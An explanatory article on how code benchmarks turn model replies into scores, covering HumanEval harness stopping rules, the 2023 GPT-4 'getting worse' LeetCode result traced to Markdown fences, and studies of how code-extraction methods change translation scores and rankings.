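# Format failures in the evaluation of code models: placeholder outputs and extraction errors

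## How a model's reply becomes a benchmark score

A code benchmark is a set of programming problems with automatic tests, which researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. Software called the harness prompts the model with each problem, extracts a program from the model's reply, and runs it against the tests. The harness then computes the score from the number of problems whose tests all pass.

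A failed problem often means that the model could not solve it. But the tests run on a program that the harness assembles from the reply, so a problem can also fail for reasons that have little to do with programming skill. A format failure is a failed test caused by the form of the output or by how the harness parsed it, rather than by a wrong program. In some cases the model writes placeholder output where the code should be. This can be a comment such as `# Your code here`, a stub (a function body that does nothing, such as `pass`), or both. In others the model writes a working program, but an extraction error spoils it. Extraction is the step that takes the program out of the reply, and an extraction error occurs when that step misses, cuts or corrupts what the model wrote.

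This process is easiest to see in HumanEval. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark together with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. It has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already had solutions to many published ones, and the model might have seen them. Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem, and GPT-3 solved none. HumanEval is now almost too easy to measure ability. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) lists a score of 93.2% for Gemma-4-E2B, a small model. HumanEval is still a useful example because it is short and public, and many harnesses implement it, each a little differently.

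### One function from prompt to score

One of the simpler HumanEval problems is `incr_list`, which a single Codex attempt solves with a probability of 0.9. The prompt consists of the signature, `def incr_list(l: list):`, a docstring (the description under a Python signature) explaining that the function should return the list with every element increased by one, and two worked examples. This is a completion prompt, which gives the model the start of a file to continue and contains no request or question.

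The model adds text one token, or short chunk of characters, at a time. A good continuation here is a single line, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, indented inside the function. *Programming Capabilities*, a Northeastern University course assignment, warns students that the model keeps generating past the end of the function and that someone has to cut off the extra text.

Chen and colleagues clipped it with a stopping rule. Generation ends at the first line break that `class`, `def`, `#`, `if` or `print` follows directly. The rule leans on Python's layout, in which everything inside a function is indented, so one of these words at the left margin normally means that the function is over and the model has moved on to something else. An `if` inside the function has spaces in front of it and does not match, as *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), which uses the same five strings, points out.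 (The Northeastern list leaves out `#`, so even this short rule exists in more than one version.)

Extraction hardly existed at this stage. Whatever came before the stop was the function body. OpenAI's *human eval*, the original harness, takes one record per attempt and specifies its content as "Completion only without the prompt". It joins the prompt, the completion and the tests into one program. With the worked examples left out and one invented test in place of the real ones, the program for `incr_list` looks like this:

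```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1."""  # from the prompt
    return [i + 1 for i in l]                           # from the model

def check(candidate):                                   # from the benchmark
    assert candidate([1, 2, 3]) == [2, 3, 4]

check(incr_list)                                        # runs the test
```

The harness runs this code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because code from a model may do damage. It also sets a time limit. EvalScope's *HumanEval*, a current implementation, allows four seconds per problem by default, while *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) allowed ten. An attempt passes if every assertion holds and fails if there is a single false assertion, error or timeout, with no partial credit.

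The usual summary is pass@1, the share of problems solved when the model gets one attempt at each. It is the simplest case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues estimated pass@k by drawing n attempts per problem (they used 200), counting the c correct ones, and averaging this over all problems:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. For k = 1 it equals (n − c)/n, and the expression simplifies to c/n. If a harness draws one attempt per problem, pass@1 is the number of solved problems divided by 164, so each solved problem adds 0.61 percentage points.

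The harness alone can change a benchmark score by a fraction of a percentage point. In *Solution or Skeleton?*, Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with two versions of their generation code and got scores of 42.7% (70 problems solved) and 42.1% (69 problems). They therefore compare scores only within one version.

### Four replies that score zero

These examples assume the plain 2021 harness, which cuts each reply at any of the five stop strings, appends what remains to the prompt and runs the combined code. The four replies to the `incr_list` prompt below are invented.

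One opens with the sentence "Here is the function", gives a correct function and closes with a remark on how it works. The opening sentence is not Python, so the program breaks with a syntax error before any test runs. (The stopping rule also cuts this reply at its `def` line, but by then the damage is done.)

Another reply has the body `return [add_one(i) for i in l]` and defines the helper `add_one` below it, at the left margin. The program is correct as written, but the stopping rule removes everything from the second `def` onward, including the helper. The test then fails because Python cannot find `add_one`.

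A model could also write only `pass` as the function body. This is valid Python, so the function runs, but it returns the empty value `None` and fails the first assertion.

The body might instead be `return l + [1]`, which appends 1 to the list rather than adding 1 to each element. This code runs, but it returns `[1, 2, 3, 1]` and also fails the first assertion.

| Reply | What happens in the sandbox | What the zero shows about the model |
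|---|---|---|
| Correct function inside an explanation | Syntax error, no test runs | It solved the problem in a form the harness could not run |
| Correct function, helper cut off | Name error during the test | It solved the problem and the harness deleted part of the solution |
| `pass` | Returns `None`, assertion fails | It wrote no solution; whether it could have is open |
| `return l + [1]` | Returns a wrong list, assertion fails | It tried and got the problem wrong |

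Each of the four replies contributes zero to pass@1. OpenAI lists only three outcomes for an attempt, "passed", "timed out" and "failed", and all four replies count as "failed". The Python error message helps somewhat, since a syntax error or a missing name is a reason to check the extraction step. But `pass` and a wrong algorithm both end in the same failed assertion, so a person or a program has to inspect the function body to tell them apart.

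A `pass` reply is hard to classify. It contains no algorithm that could be wrong, so the failure is one of form, but a model that cannot solve the problem might also write `pass`. Zhang and colleagues report a case in which the model could produce a solution. On problem 79 of HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B wrote `# Your code here`, then `pass`, and failed. When the researchers blocked placeholder openings during generation, the model wrote a two-line solution that passed, using the same prompt. A single task cannot show how common this is, but it shows that `pass` does not always mean the model is unable to solve the problem.

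### Why chat replies broke the design

The 2021 design suited the base models of the time, which were trained only to continue text and had many Python files in their training data. In ordinary code, the most likely continuation of a signature and docstring is the function body. The fit was still imperfect, because programming exercises begin the same way. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* blocked the tokens `pass` and `...` during its HumanEval runs because they would be a proper continuation if the model were writing an exercise.

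An instruct model has had further training to follow instructions. It normally receives its prompt through a chat template, markup that presents the text as a turn in a conversation, and it replies conversationally. It may repeat the function signature, put the code in a fenced block (between two lines of three backticks, as in Markdown) and add some explanation. This helps human readers, but if a harness pastes the reply under the docstring, the backticks alone cause a syntax error.

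Hajali and Budvytis (2023), in *Function-constrained Program Synthesis*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on HumanEval with the bare prompt, then with the added instruction "Complete the code.", and then with detailed format instructions and a parser to extract the code. GPT-4 scored 67.1%, 73.7% and 85.4%, and GPT-3.5 scored 34.1%, 70.0% and 71.3%. The problems were the same each time, and Hajali and Budvytis conclude that many of the failures with the bare prompt may come from formatting rather than a lack of coding ability.

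That seems right for a good part of the gap, but this design can't show how much, because the last step changed the instructions and the parser together. A new instruction may also change the program a model writes, not just the wrapping around it. Oddly, for GPT-3.5, three words of instruction raised the score by nearly 36 points, while the parser and its detailed instructions added barely one more.

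A smaller but cleaner example changes only how the replies are processed. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) reports that Dream 7B, a model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right, scored around 8% below its published HumanEval result when its raw output was tested directly. Some of the answers were in fenced code blocks, and extracting the function from them reduced the gap to under 2%.

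Harnesses address formatting both in the prompt and when extracting code from the reply. EvalScope and Inspect Evals' *HumanEval* put the same instruction before each problem, telling the model to reply with only the function's code. EvalScope still extracts the code from any Markdown blocks in the reply. Whoever writes the harness decides how to handle several blocks or none. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) takes the longest fenced Python block and, if there is none, treats the whole reply as a continuation of the prompt. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* also deletes any repeated copy of the prompt. These choices are sensible, but each will mishandle some replies. For example, the longest-block rule discards a one-line solution if a longer block of usage examples follows it.

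The choice of prompt has also become a setting. In NVIDIA's *BigCode Evaluations*, plain HumanEval needs a text-completion interface, and the instruct version needs a chat interface. EvalPlus, a framework that adds many more tests to HumanEval, uses a chat prompt if the model's files include a chat template. Some base models ship with a template, so they get the chat prompt unless the user sets a flag to prevent it.

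Mistakes in this layer can last. The *HumanEval* page of lm-evaluation-harness, another open-source harness, recommends a separate variant for instruct models, in which the harness writes the start of the reply and the model continues it. The page's changelog for 30 June 2025 records a corrected prompt format and a fix for a bug in locating the code block. According to the release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, this work brought the results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into line with the official scores. Comparisons of instruct scores from before and after that date therefore partly reflect the change in parsing.

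Stopping rules fail in a new way on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The clearest measurement comes from multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, not from code. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined RedSage-Bench, a benchmark whose harness stops generation at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 produces a line break early in its reasoning, so the harness received an empty reply every time and the score was 0.0%. The model scored 85.9% without the stopping rule, on the same questions and with the same extractor.

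### When format raises a score

Errors of this kind can also inflate a model's score, because some harnesses repair the code they extract. *Review Beats Planning* (Miller, 2026) describes a pipeline that strips the fences, removes repeated signatures, normalises indentation, cuts trailing text and checks at each step that the result compiles. Fixing the indentation, unlike stripping the fences, changes the program, so the benchmark might record a pass where a user who copied the original code into a file would have got an error.

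Wrong programs can pass weak tests. In an example run in the EvalPlus documentation, GPT-4's answers score 88.4% on the original HumanEval tests and 76.8% once the extra tests are added. Even a stub can pass if a test checks only that the function runs, or if the expected result is `None`.

The risk is greater when nobody runs the code. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) studied an evaluation in which a language model judges each answer by reading it. The judge often approved code that could not run. In most cases, a mismatched closing bracket kept the code from running. With 128 attempts per problem, one model's score fell from 96.44% to 66.51% when the approvals for invalid code were removed.

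## GPT-4 in 2023: the score fell while the code improved

In the summer of 2023 a format failure made international news. ChatGPT users had been complaining that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse, and Gizmodo quoted a denial from Peter Welinder, a vice president at the company: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." On 18 July Lingjiao Chen (not the Chen of the HumanEval paper), Zaharia and Zou (2023) released *LLM Drifts*, which compared the answers of the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to the same questions. Zou told VentureBeat that the complaints had prompted the research. Between March and June, GPT-4's score on the code test fell from 52% to 10%, but it rose from 52% to 70% when everything except the code was removed from the replies.

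### Fifty easy problems

OpenAI kept dated snapshots of its models available to developers, so the researchers could give the same prompts to the March and June versions. They built a new problem set for code because the models might have seen solutions to the established benchmarks during training. The set contained the 50 most recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website that offers programming exercises and checks answers automatically. The earliest public solutions to these problems were from December 2022.

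Each prompt contained the problem description and LeetCode's Python template for the answer, and the model had to return only the code. The researchers sent every reply, unedited, to LeetCode's online judge, which runs submissions against the site's tests. They called a reply "directly executable" if the judge accepted it.

This harness had no extraction step, so only the instruction kept explanations and Markdown out of the replies. GPT-4 followed it in March. In the researchers' June example, the program is almost the same, with a few more comments, but it is inside a fenced block, and the backticks meant that none of LeetCode's tests could run. The researchers suspect that the backticks were there to make the code display properly in chat interfaces.

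### Two scores for the same replies

The researchers also removed the non-code text and checked the programs again. Their percentages convert to whole numbers of problems out of 50. The last column counts rescues, the problems that pass only after the clean-up.

| Version | Passed unedited | Passed after clean-up | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 26 (52%) | 26 (52%) | 0 |
| GPT-4, June | 5 (10%) | 35 (70%) | 30 |
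| GPT-3.5, March | 11 (22%) | 23 (46%) | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 1 (2%) | 24 (48%) | 23 |

GPT-4 solved 21 fewer problems in June than in March when its replies were graded unedited, but nine more after the extra text was removed. Of its 45 failures in June, 30 were format failures, and the clean-up left 15, compared with 24 in March. Unlike in Hajali and Budvytis's experiment, only the processing of the replies changed, so the form of the output accounts for the whole 60-point difference between the two June scores.

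The clean-up also cuts GPT-4's March lead over GPT-3.5 from 15 problems on the unedited replies to three. Most of the original lead came from GPT-4's tendency to return bare code. About half of GPT-3.5's correct programs were already failing because of formatting in March, before the update that drew attention. By June GPT-4's lead on the cleaned programs had grown to 11.

The fall from 26 to 5 is far too large to be chance, but the rise from 26 to 35 is less certain. If the two results were independent samples, a gap of nine problems would occur by chance roughly 6 to 10% of the time, depending on the statistical test. A problem-by-problem comparison would be more informative, since both versions had the same 50 problems. Some solutions had been public for months by June, so a few may have been in the newer version's training data. GPT-3.5's gain of one problem is very weak evidence of improvement.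 The cleaned scores therefore rule out a collapse in GPT-4's coding and make an improvement likely, but its size is uncertain.

The same researchers also tested an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and there GPT-4's formatting seems to have improved. The agent was built with LangChain, a framework for software that uses language models. LangChain required each reply to state an action followed by text. GPT-4's answers matched the reference exactly on 1.2% of questions in March and on 37.8% in June. In one March example, GPT-4 found the correct answer but did not use the required format, so LangChain could not parse the output. The researchers offer this as one explanation for the low March score. They also conclude that GPT-4 got worse at following instructions over these months, which fits the code test. The LangChain result suggests that this decline was not uniform,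 because the June version seems to have followed LangChain's format better than the March version did.

### Capability and behaviour

Within about a day, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that many people had misread the results because they confused capability with behaviour. A capability is something a model can do, but the model may not show it in its behaviour, which is how it responds to a particular prompt.

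Narayanan and Kapoor tie the distinction between capability and behaviour to how companies train chatbots. Capabilities come from pre-training, a long and expensive first stage that companies do not repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and more frequent, shapes behaviour and can bring out or suppress a capability. On this account, a model's behaviour may change a lot between updates while its capabilities stay about the same. They found nothing in the paper that contradicted this. In the code test, they wrote, the newer GPT-4 added text to be more helpful, and the evaluation penalized it for that.

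The cleaned scores support them on the main point, since GPT-4 could still write the programs. But the scores fit less well with the idea that capabilities hardly change. If GPT-4 really did solve more problems in June, fine-tuning had either brought out an ability that was already there or added to it, and a test score cannot distinguish the two. A cleaned score still measures behaviour, with one source of failure removed. (The account has also aged. Developers now do a lot of training after pre-training specifically to make models better at coding.)

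Their criticism of the mathematics test follows the same logic. The first version of the paper asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". The fall in accuracy therefore reflected a change in the model's default answer rather than a loss of mathematical skill.

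The researchers then added 500 composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's score still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor had judged all the versions equally bad. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while the researchers sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even.

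### Did the first test measure correctness?

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the researchers "don't evaluate the correctness of the code" and check only that a reply forms a complete, valid program with nothing extra. The October 2023 version of the paper contradicts this. It defines a directly executable answer as one that "is valid Python and passes its tests" and reports the cleaned scores alongside the unedited ones.

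The score almost certainly depended on LeetCode's tests from the start, although the name "directly executable" obscured this. The researchers could have changed their measure after the criticism, but the March results make this unlikely. GPT-4's March replies contained no extra text that affected the score, yet 24 of the 50 failed. If the test had checked only for valid Python, GPT-4 would have had to write invalid Python for nearly half of a set of easy problems. The scores for the unedited replies also barely changed, from 50% and 10% in Gizmodo's July report to 52% and 10% in the October version. Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about what the score measured but right that the drop came from formatting.

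The first version of the paper, in July, covered four tasks and reported the fall in directly executable code. The changelog of *LLM Drifts* records an update on 1 August with four new tasks, more varied queries for an existing one and "additional analysis in the paper". The cleaned scores seem to have been added in that update. Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor the July press reports mention them. For about two weeks, then, the public discussion included the original score of 10% but not the cleaned score of 70%. The researchers shared the models' replies, so in principle anyone could have removed the backticks and submitted the programs again. Narayanan and Kapoor extended the mathematics test but not the code test.

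Even after the correction, it was easy to miss that the code had improved. The October abstract mentions only that both models made more formatting mistakes in June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a shorter paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, kept just the mathematics and code tasks. The full study later appeared in the Harvard Data Science Review as *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, according to Price (2024), in *Journal Article*.

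### What the change meant for developers

In the October version, the researchers accept that the code became more correct but still call the formatting change a problem, because the prompt asked for code only and GPT-4 had followed that instruction in March. Their complaint holds whether or not following a format counts as part of coding ability. A program that passed GPT-4's replies straight to a Python interpreter would have failed on most of them, even though the new code was better. The researchers add that such a change can be hard to detect inside larger software. Zou told VentureBeat that a sudden change in a model's behaviour "can actually break your entire stack".

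Other computer scientists described the same difficulty in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Kathy McKeown of Columbia University said that people learn how to prompt a model and then have to prompt it differently when it changes. Her colleague Vishal Misra, who had built data interfaces with GPT, said that an application can start to malfunction because the model it runs on has changed without notice.

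Narayanan and Kapoor also think that changes in behaviour can break products. They write that it is "little comfort" to frustrated users to hear that a capability still exists if they need new prompts to get at it. Snapshots helped only for a while, because OpenAI maintained each one for a few months and then required developers to move to a newer version. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to reading changes in behaviour as a loss of ability, so the two sides disagree less than the public argument suggested.

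The effect of this change on an application depended on whether its code already removed the fence, which takes a few lines. If it did, the number of problems GPT-4 solved would have risen from 26 to 35, but if the application relied on the instruction alone, the number would have fallen from 26 to 5. The hard part was noticing the problem, particularly if the application recorded only that a program had failed.

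### How the press reported it

Much of the coverage treated the lower score as a decline in skill. Gizmodo wrote that GPT-4's coding ability had "deteriorated". The same article paraphrased Zaharia and Zou as saying that the newer replies included more text and that the code needed editing more often, which points to a different explanation. Zou suggested that much of the change could come from the model "being more conversational".

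SiliconANGLE (2023) came closer, describing directly executable code as code that runs without any modifications. It reported a drop of "more than 40%", which is correct in percentage points, but relative to the March score the drop was about 80%. VentureBeat wrote that the models produced code with more formatting errors, and it quoted Narayanan's objection that the paper showed a change in behaviour rather than a decrease in capability. In Fortune, Confino (2023) wrote mostly about the prime-number test and said only that the code results varied in a similar way.

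Scientific American's August article was more careful. It said GPT-4 had begun to add "accurate (but potentially disruptive) descriptions" to its code, and Zou told the magazine it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse overall. But the article did not report that more of the programs passed once the extra text was removed.

DW's *Is ChatGPT getting dumber?* (2023) reported the fall in the mathematics score and "a similar drop in performance" for code, but did not mention formatting. It offered model collapse, the idea that models deteriorate when developers train them on text from earlier models, as a possible explanation for ChatGPT getting worse. The code test gave no sign of such deterioration, and removing the text around the programs was enough to reverse the drop.

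## Code translation: the same models under different extraction methods

Removing the text around the code was enough to recover the programs of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which came from the same company. Most benchmarks compare models from several developers, which present their code in different ways. An extraction method that works for one model may fail on another, so the choice of method can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

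The most detailed measurements of this effect come from research on code translation, which means rewriting a program in another programming language without changing its behavior. Pan, Ibrahimzada and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, reported average success rates between 2.1% and 47.3%, and 77.8% of the failed translations did not compile. Macedo, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format on the Evaluation*, suspected that many such failures came from the format of the reply and tested this on 11 open instruct models.

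Macedo and colleagues used programs collected by Pan and colleagues, 200 in each of five languages (C, C++, Go, Java and Python). Each program reads input, prints a result and comes with one test. Translating every program into the other four languages would give 4,000 tasks. Macedo and colleagues dropped the longest programs and balanced the language pairs, which left 3,820 tasks, or 191 for each of the 20 pairs. The models had between 1 billion and 46.7 billion parameters and came from four families: CodeLlama, WizardCoder, Magicoder and Mixtral. They always generated the most likely token, so a rerun should give the same replies.

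### What the replies looked like

Macedo and colleagues sorted a sample of 440 replies per prompt by hand. The code came in three forms: bare code, code in a fenced block, and code with a closing fence but no opening one, which they call unbalanced backticks. Each form occurred with and without extra text, such as an explanation. Of the six combinations, only bare code without extra text can go straight to a compiler.

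They compared two prompts. The "reference" prompt, from Pan and colleagues, contains the source program, a one-line request to translate it, and a final label such as "Python Code:". The "vanilla" prompt follows the format recommended by each model's developer, describes the model as a skilled software developer, and includes an instruction to respond with code only.

| | Reference prompt | Vanilla prompt |
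|---|---|---|
| Bare code, with or without extra text | 89.55% | 43.86% |
| Extra text, in any form of reply | 32.73% | 59.32% |
| Ready to compile | 59.5% | 26.36% |

Models produced nearly twice as much extra text when the prompt demanded only code as when it did not. Macedo and colleagues call this surprising but do not test the cause. The most likely reason is that the reference prompt works as a completion prompt, since code naturally follows "Python Code:", while the recommended formats lead an instruct model to respond conversationally. The two prompts also differ in wording, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

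By these figures, between 40.5% and 73.6% of the replies needed some processing, depending on the prompt. (The abstract gives a range of 26.4% to 73.7%, but 26.4% appears to be the share of vanilla replies that needed none.)

### The regular expression and the controlled prompt

To extract the code, Macedo and colleagues wrote a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. It works in three steps:

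1. Find the marker at which the model's response begins. This keeps the pattern from matching the source program, which stands earlier in the prompt.
2. Go to the next three backticks, and skip the name of a programming language if one follows.
3. Take everything up to the closing backticks.

The pattern finds nothing in a reply that has no fenced block, even if the reply is a perfect program.

They therefore also wrote a "controlled" prompt, which adds to the vanilla prompt an instruction to put the code between triple backticks. It also opens the fenced block, so the model only has to write the program and close the block. The regular expression matches the prompt's backticks as the opening fence.

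Four measures describe the results, all as shares of the total number of translations:

- **Match success rate:** the pattern finds something to extract.
- **Extraction success rate:** the extracted text is source code. Macedo and colleagues checked this by hand.
- **Compilation rate:** the result compiles.
- **Computational accuracy:** the translated program gives the same output as the original on the test input. With one attempt per task, this is equivalent to pass@1.

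On a sample of 440 replies to the controlled prompt, the match success rate was 95.45% and the extraction success rate was 92.73%. The rates differ because the pattern captured ordinary English instead of code in 12 replies, all from Mixtral.

### Three scores for each model

Macedo and colleagues then scored all 3,820 translations under three conditions: the vanilla prompt with no extraction, the vanilla prompt with the regular expression, and the controlled prompt with the regular expression. The first two conditions differ only in extraction and the last two only in the prompt, so the design separates two effects that Hajali and Budvytis's experiment combined.

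All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, no extraction | Accuracy, regular expression | Accuracy, controlled prompt and regular expression | Match rate, vanilla prompt | Match rate, controlled prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder Python 34B | 0 | 15.42 | 43.85 | 28.48 | 99.4 |
| Magicoder-S-CL 7B | 0 | 43.12 | 43.30 | 99.35 | 99.0 |
| CodeLlama Instruct 13B | 18.51 | 0 | 38.12 | 0.68 | 96.9 |
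| Magicoder-CL 7B | 0 | 32.02 | 37.33 | 67.98 | 88.5 |
| WizardCoder Python 13B | 0.1 | 27.64 | 36.20 | 71.28 | 98.9 |
| WizardCoder Python 7B | 10.13 | 15.79 | 34.11 | 40.65 | 98.3 |
| CodeLlama Instruct 34B | 5.18 | 13.17 | 34.06 | 40.16 | 98.1 |
| CodeLlama Instruct 7B | 18.30 | 1.83 | 33.27 | 6.60 | 94.2 |
| WizardCoder 3B | 0.55 | 29.92 | 32.28 | 68.09 | 96.9 |
| WizardCoder 1B | 0.03 | 17.25 | 18.61 | 72.91 | 96.8 |
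| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.28 | 35.60 | 0 | 82.20 | 60.4 |
| Average | 4.92 | 20.98 | 31.92 | 52.58 | 93.40 |

Average accuracy rose from 4.92% to 20.98% with the regular expression and to 31.92% with the controlled prompt as well. The average compilation rate rose in parallel, from 7.95% to 35.74% and then 52.19%. (The paper's text gives 35.74% as the average accuracy in the last condition, but in the results table this is the compilation rate with the regular expression alone.)

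Magicoder-S-CL is the clearest case. It almost always put its code in a fenced block, so the same replies scored 0% without extraction and 43.12% with it. About 1,650 correct translations had failed because of the text around them. The controlled prompt barely raised the score, because the model already used the format the extraction pattern required.

Extraction lowered CodeLlama Instruct 13B's score from 18.51% to zero. The model mostly wrote bare code, which gave it the best score of any model when the replies went straight to the compiler, but the regular expression found a fenced block in fewer than 1% of its replies. About 700 translations that had passed without extraction failed with it. A task that passes only before a change to the evaluation is called a break, the opposite of a rescue.

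Mayer, Heumann and Aßenmacher (2024), in *Can OpenSource beat ChatGPT?*, found a similar formatting failure when they gave 89 LeetCode problems to five chatbots. Code Llama consistently put its code in ordinary text instead of a code block, where it lost the indentation that Python needs. They restored the indentation by hand for all 89 answers, and eight passed.

Trying the whole reply whenever the regular expression found nothing, as some HumanEval harnesses do, would have prevented CodeLlama's breaks. A reply that runs as it stands has no fences around the code, so the translations that passed without extraction should not overlap with those that passed through the regular expression. The average with this fallback would therefore have been about 25.9%, the sum of the first two averages. The fallback would not have helped WizardCoder Python 34B. In a sample of 350 of its replies, every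 one had extra text or some form other than bare code, and the regular expression matched only 28.48% of its replies overall.

WizardCoder Python 34B scored 0% without extraction and 15.42% with the regular expression. Adding the controlled prompt raised its score to 43.85%, the best in the study. Its lead over Magicoder-S-CL, a 7-billion-parameter model, is 0.55 points, or 21 translations out of 3,820, which is too small to rank the two. Without extraction, both models scored zero, and the two smaller CodeLlama models appeared to be the best translators.

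The models might also have translated better with the new prompt, but the figures give no sign of this. For the ten models other than Mixtral, about 40% of the matched replies passed the test with the vanilla prompt and about 36% with the controlled prompt. The controlled prompt seems to have helped because the pattern could read more of the replies. (The comparison is rough, because the replies that matched under the vanilla prompt may have been for easier tasks.)

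Each program had only one test, so some wrong translations probably passed, although this affects all three conditions. Macedo and colleagues also did not measure accuracy with the reference prompt, so their study does not show how much of the low success rate in *Lost in Translation* came from format. Format probably accounted for a smaller share there than in their first condition, since more than twice as many replies to the reference prompt were ready to compile.

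### How Mixtral fell from 35.60% to zero

Mixtral was the largest model in the study and had the second-best score with the vanilla prompt and the regular expression. With the controlled prompt, it scored 0%, and none of its translations compiled.

The controlled prompt ended with an open fence, but Mixtral often opened a new one instead of continuing from there, then wrote the program and closed the block. The text then contained three fences. The regular expression captured whatever stood between the first two, such as an introductory sentence, and discarded the program that followed. Macedo and colleagues call this form "re-wrapped code". They read 350 of Mixtral's replies and found none in the format that the pattern was written to match.

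The match success rate hides most of this, because a match only means that the reply contained text between two code fences. The pattern matched 60.4% of Mixtral's replies to the controlled prompt. Averages hide it too. The average extraction success rate was 92.73% for a set of models in which one scored zero.

Macedo and colleagues suggest that some models have internal mechanisms that make their output format harder to control, but they do not test this. If Mixtral had kept its 35.60%, it would have come sixth in the final ranking instead of last.

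### Scoring each line: CodeTransBenchmark

In *CodeTransBenchmark*, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) built on this study and looked for an extraction method that works across models. They tested eight open models on translating programs in Go, Java and Python, with C# and Rust as additional target languages. The programs came from two existing collections, CodeNet and AVATAR, and from 14 tasks the researchers wrote. To run the models on their own hardware, they used compressed versions with about 5.5 bits per parameter.

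Their prompt asks for the code in a Markdown block, shows an example of such a block, and ends with an open fence, like Macedo and colleagues' controlled prompt. Their method, Flexible Extraction, does not rely on the model to continue from that fence. It gives every line of the reply a score. Brackets, indentation, operators, programming keywords and names such as `snake_case` add points, while bullet points, numbered items and inline code subtract them. A phrase that typically opens an explanation costs 20 points. Fences count as zero. These are some of the scores from an example in the paper, a translation from Java to Python:

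| Line | Score |
|---|---|
| A sentence that introduces the Python code | −20 |
| The opening fence | 0 |
| `import sys` | 1 |
| `n, m = map(int, input().split())` | 4 |
| `b = list(map(int, input().split()))` | 5 |
| "Explanation:" | −20 |
| A bullet point about the `map()` function | −3 |

The last line mentions code, but the penalties for the bullet point and the inline code keep its score below zero. When fences are missing or nested, the harness uses the scores to find where the program starts and ends, then repairs the fences and extracts the block. For Java, it also renames the main class to match the file name, as the compiler requires.

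Kowalczuk and colleagues compared Flexible Extraction with three simpler methods on the same replies. The first only removes the code fences. The second also removes lines that begin with known explanatory phrases. The third assumes that the model continued from the prompt's open fence and applies a regular expression, much as Macedo and colleagues did. The figures are computational accuracy in percent over all three sets of programs, and the last row is the plain average of the eight models.

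| Model | Remove fences | Remove fences and known phrases | Assume the open fence | Flexible Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 23.68 | 53.30 | 53.57 | 56.29 |
| Dolphin-Mixtral 8x7B | 24.43 | 26.02 | 25.25 | 27.53 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15.61 | 21.52 | 5.40 | 23.14 |
| Dolphin-Mistral 7B | 21.25 | 21.25 | 21.25 | 22.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.25 | 17.41 | 0.00 | 17.91 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 8.86 | 8.86 | 0.00 | 9.75 |
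| Mistral 7B | 4.13 | 7.52 | 0.16 | 8.51 |
| Dolphin-Phi-2 2.7B | 1.93 | 2.76 | 2.98 | 3.77 |
| Average | 13.89 | 19.83 | 13.58 | 21.20 |

Flexible Extraction gave the highest score for every model. Kowalczuk and colleagues report an average improvement of 7.31 percentage points, or roughly 53%, over removing the fences. More than half of the total gain came from Codestral, a model trained specifically on code, which rose from 23.68% to 56.29%. The other seven models gained 3.7 points on average. The simple list of known phrases produced most of the benefit, and the full method added only 1.4 points.

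The extraction method again changed the ranking of the models. With only the fences removed, Dolphin-Mixtral narrowly led Codestral, but with Flexible Extraction Codestral scored twice as high. Llama 3 scored zero with the method that assumed the open fence, below Dolphin-Phi-2, although Llama 3 solved nearly five times as many tasks when the extraction worked.

These zeros have much the same cause as Mixtral's in 2024. Llama 3 and Phi-3-mini began with a remark about the code instead of continuing from the code fence, so the regular expression did not capture the program. Mixtral scored 5.40% with this method and 23.14% with Flexible Extraction, so the earlier result was not specific to one prompt or one version of the regular expression.

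Later training seems to influence this habit strongly, judging by the two Dolphin models of the Mistral family. Dolphin-Mixtral is from the same family as Mixtral and is the same size, but its developers fine-tuned it on other data, including code. It lost only about two points under the fixed assumption, compared with almost 18 for Mixtral. Similarly, Mistral scored near zero under this assumption, while Dolphin-Mistral's score changed little.

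The wording of the prompt mattered less with a tolerant extractor. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared their prompt with one from Macedo and colleagues on four of the models. Three gained about one percentage point, and Dolphin-Phi-2 fell from 6.09% to 3.79%. In the 2024 study, where extraction depended on an exact format, the controlled prompt raised the average by 11 points but reduced Mixtral's score to zero.

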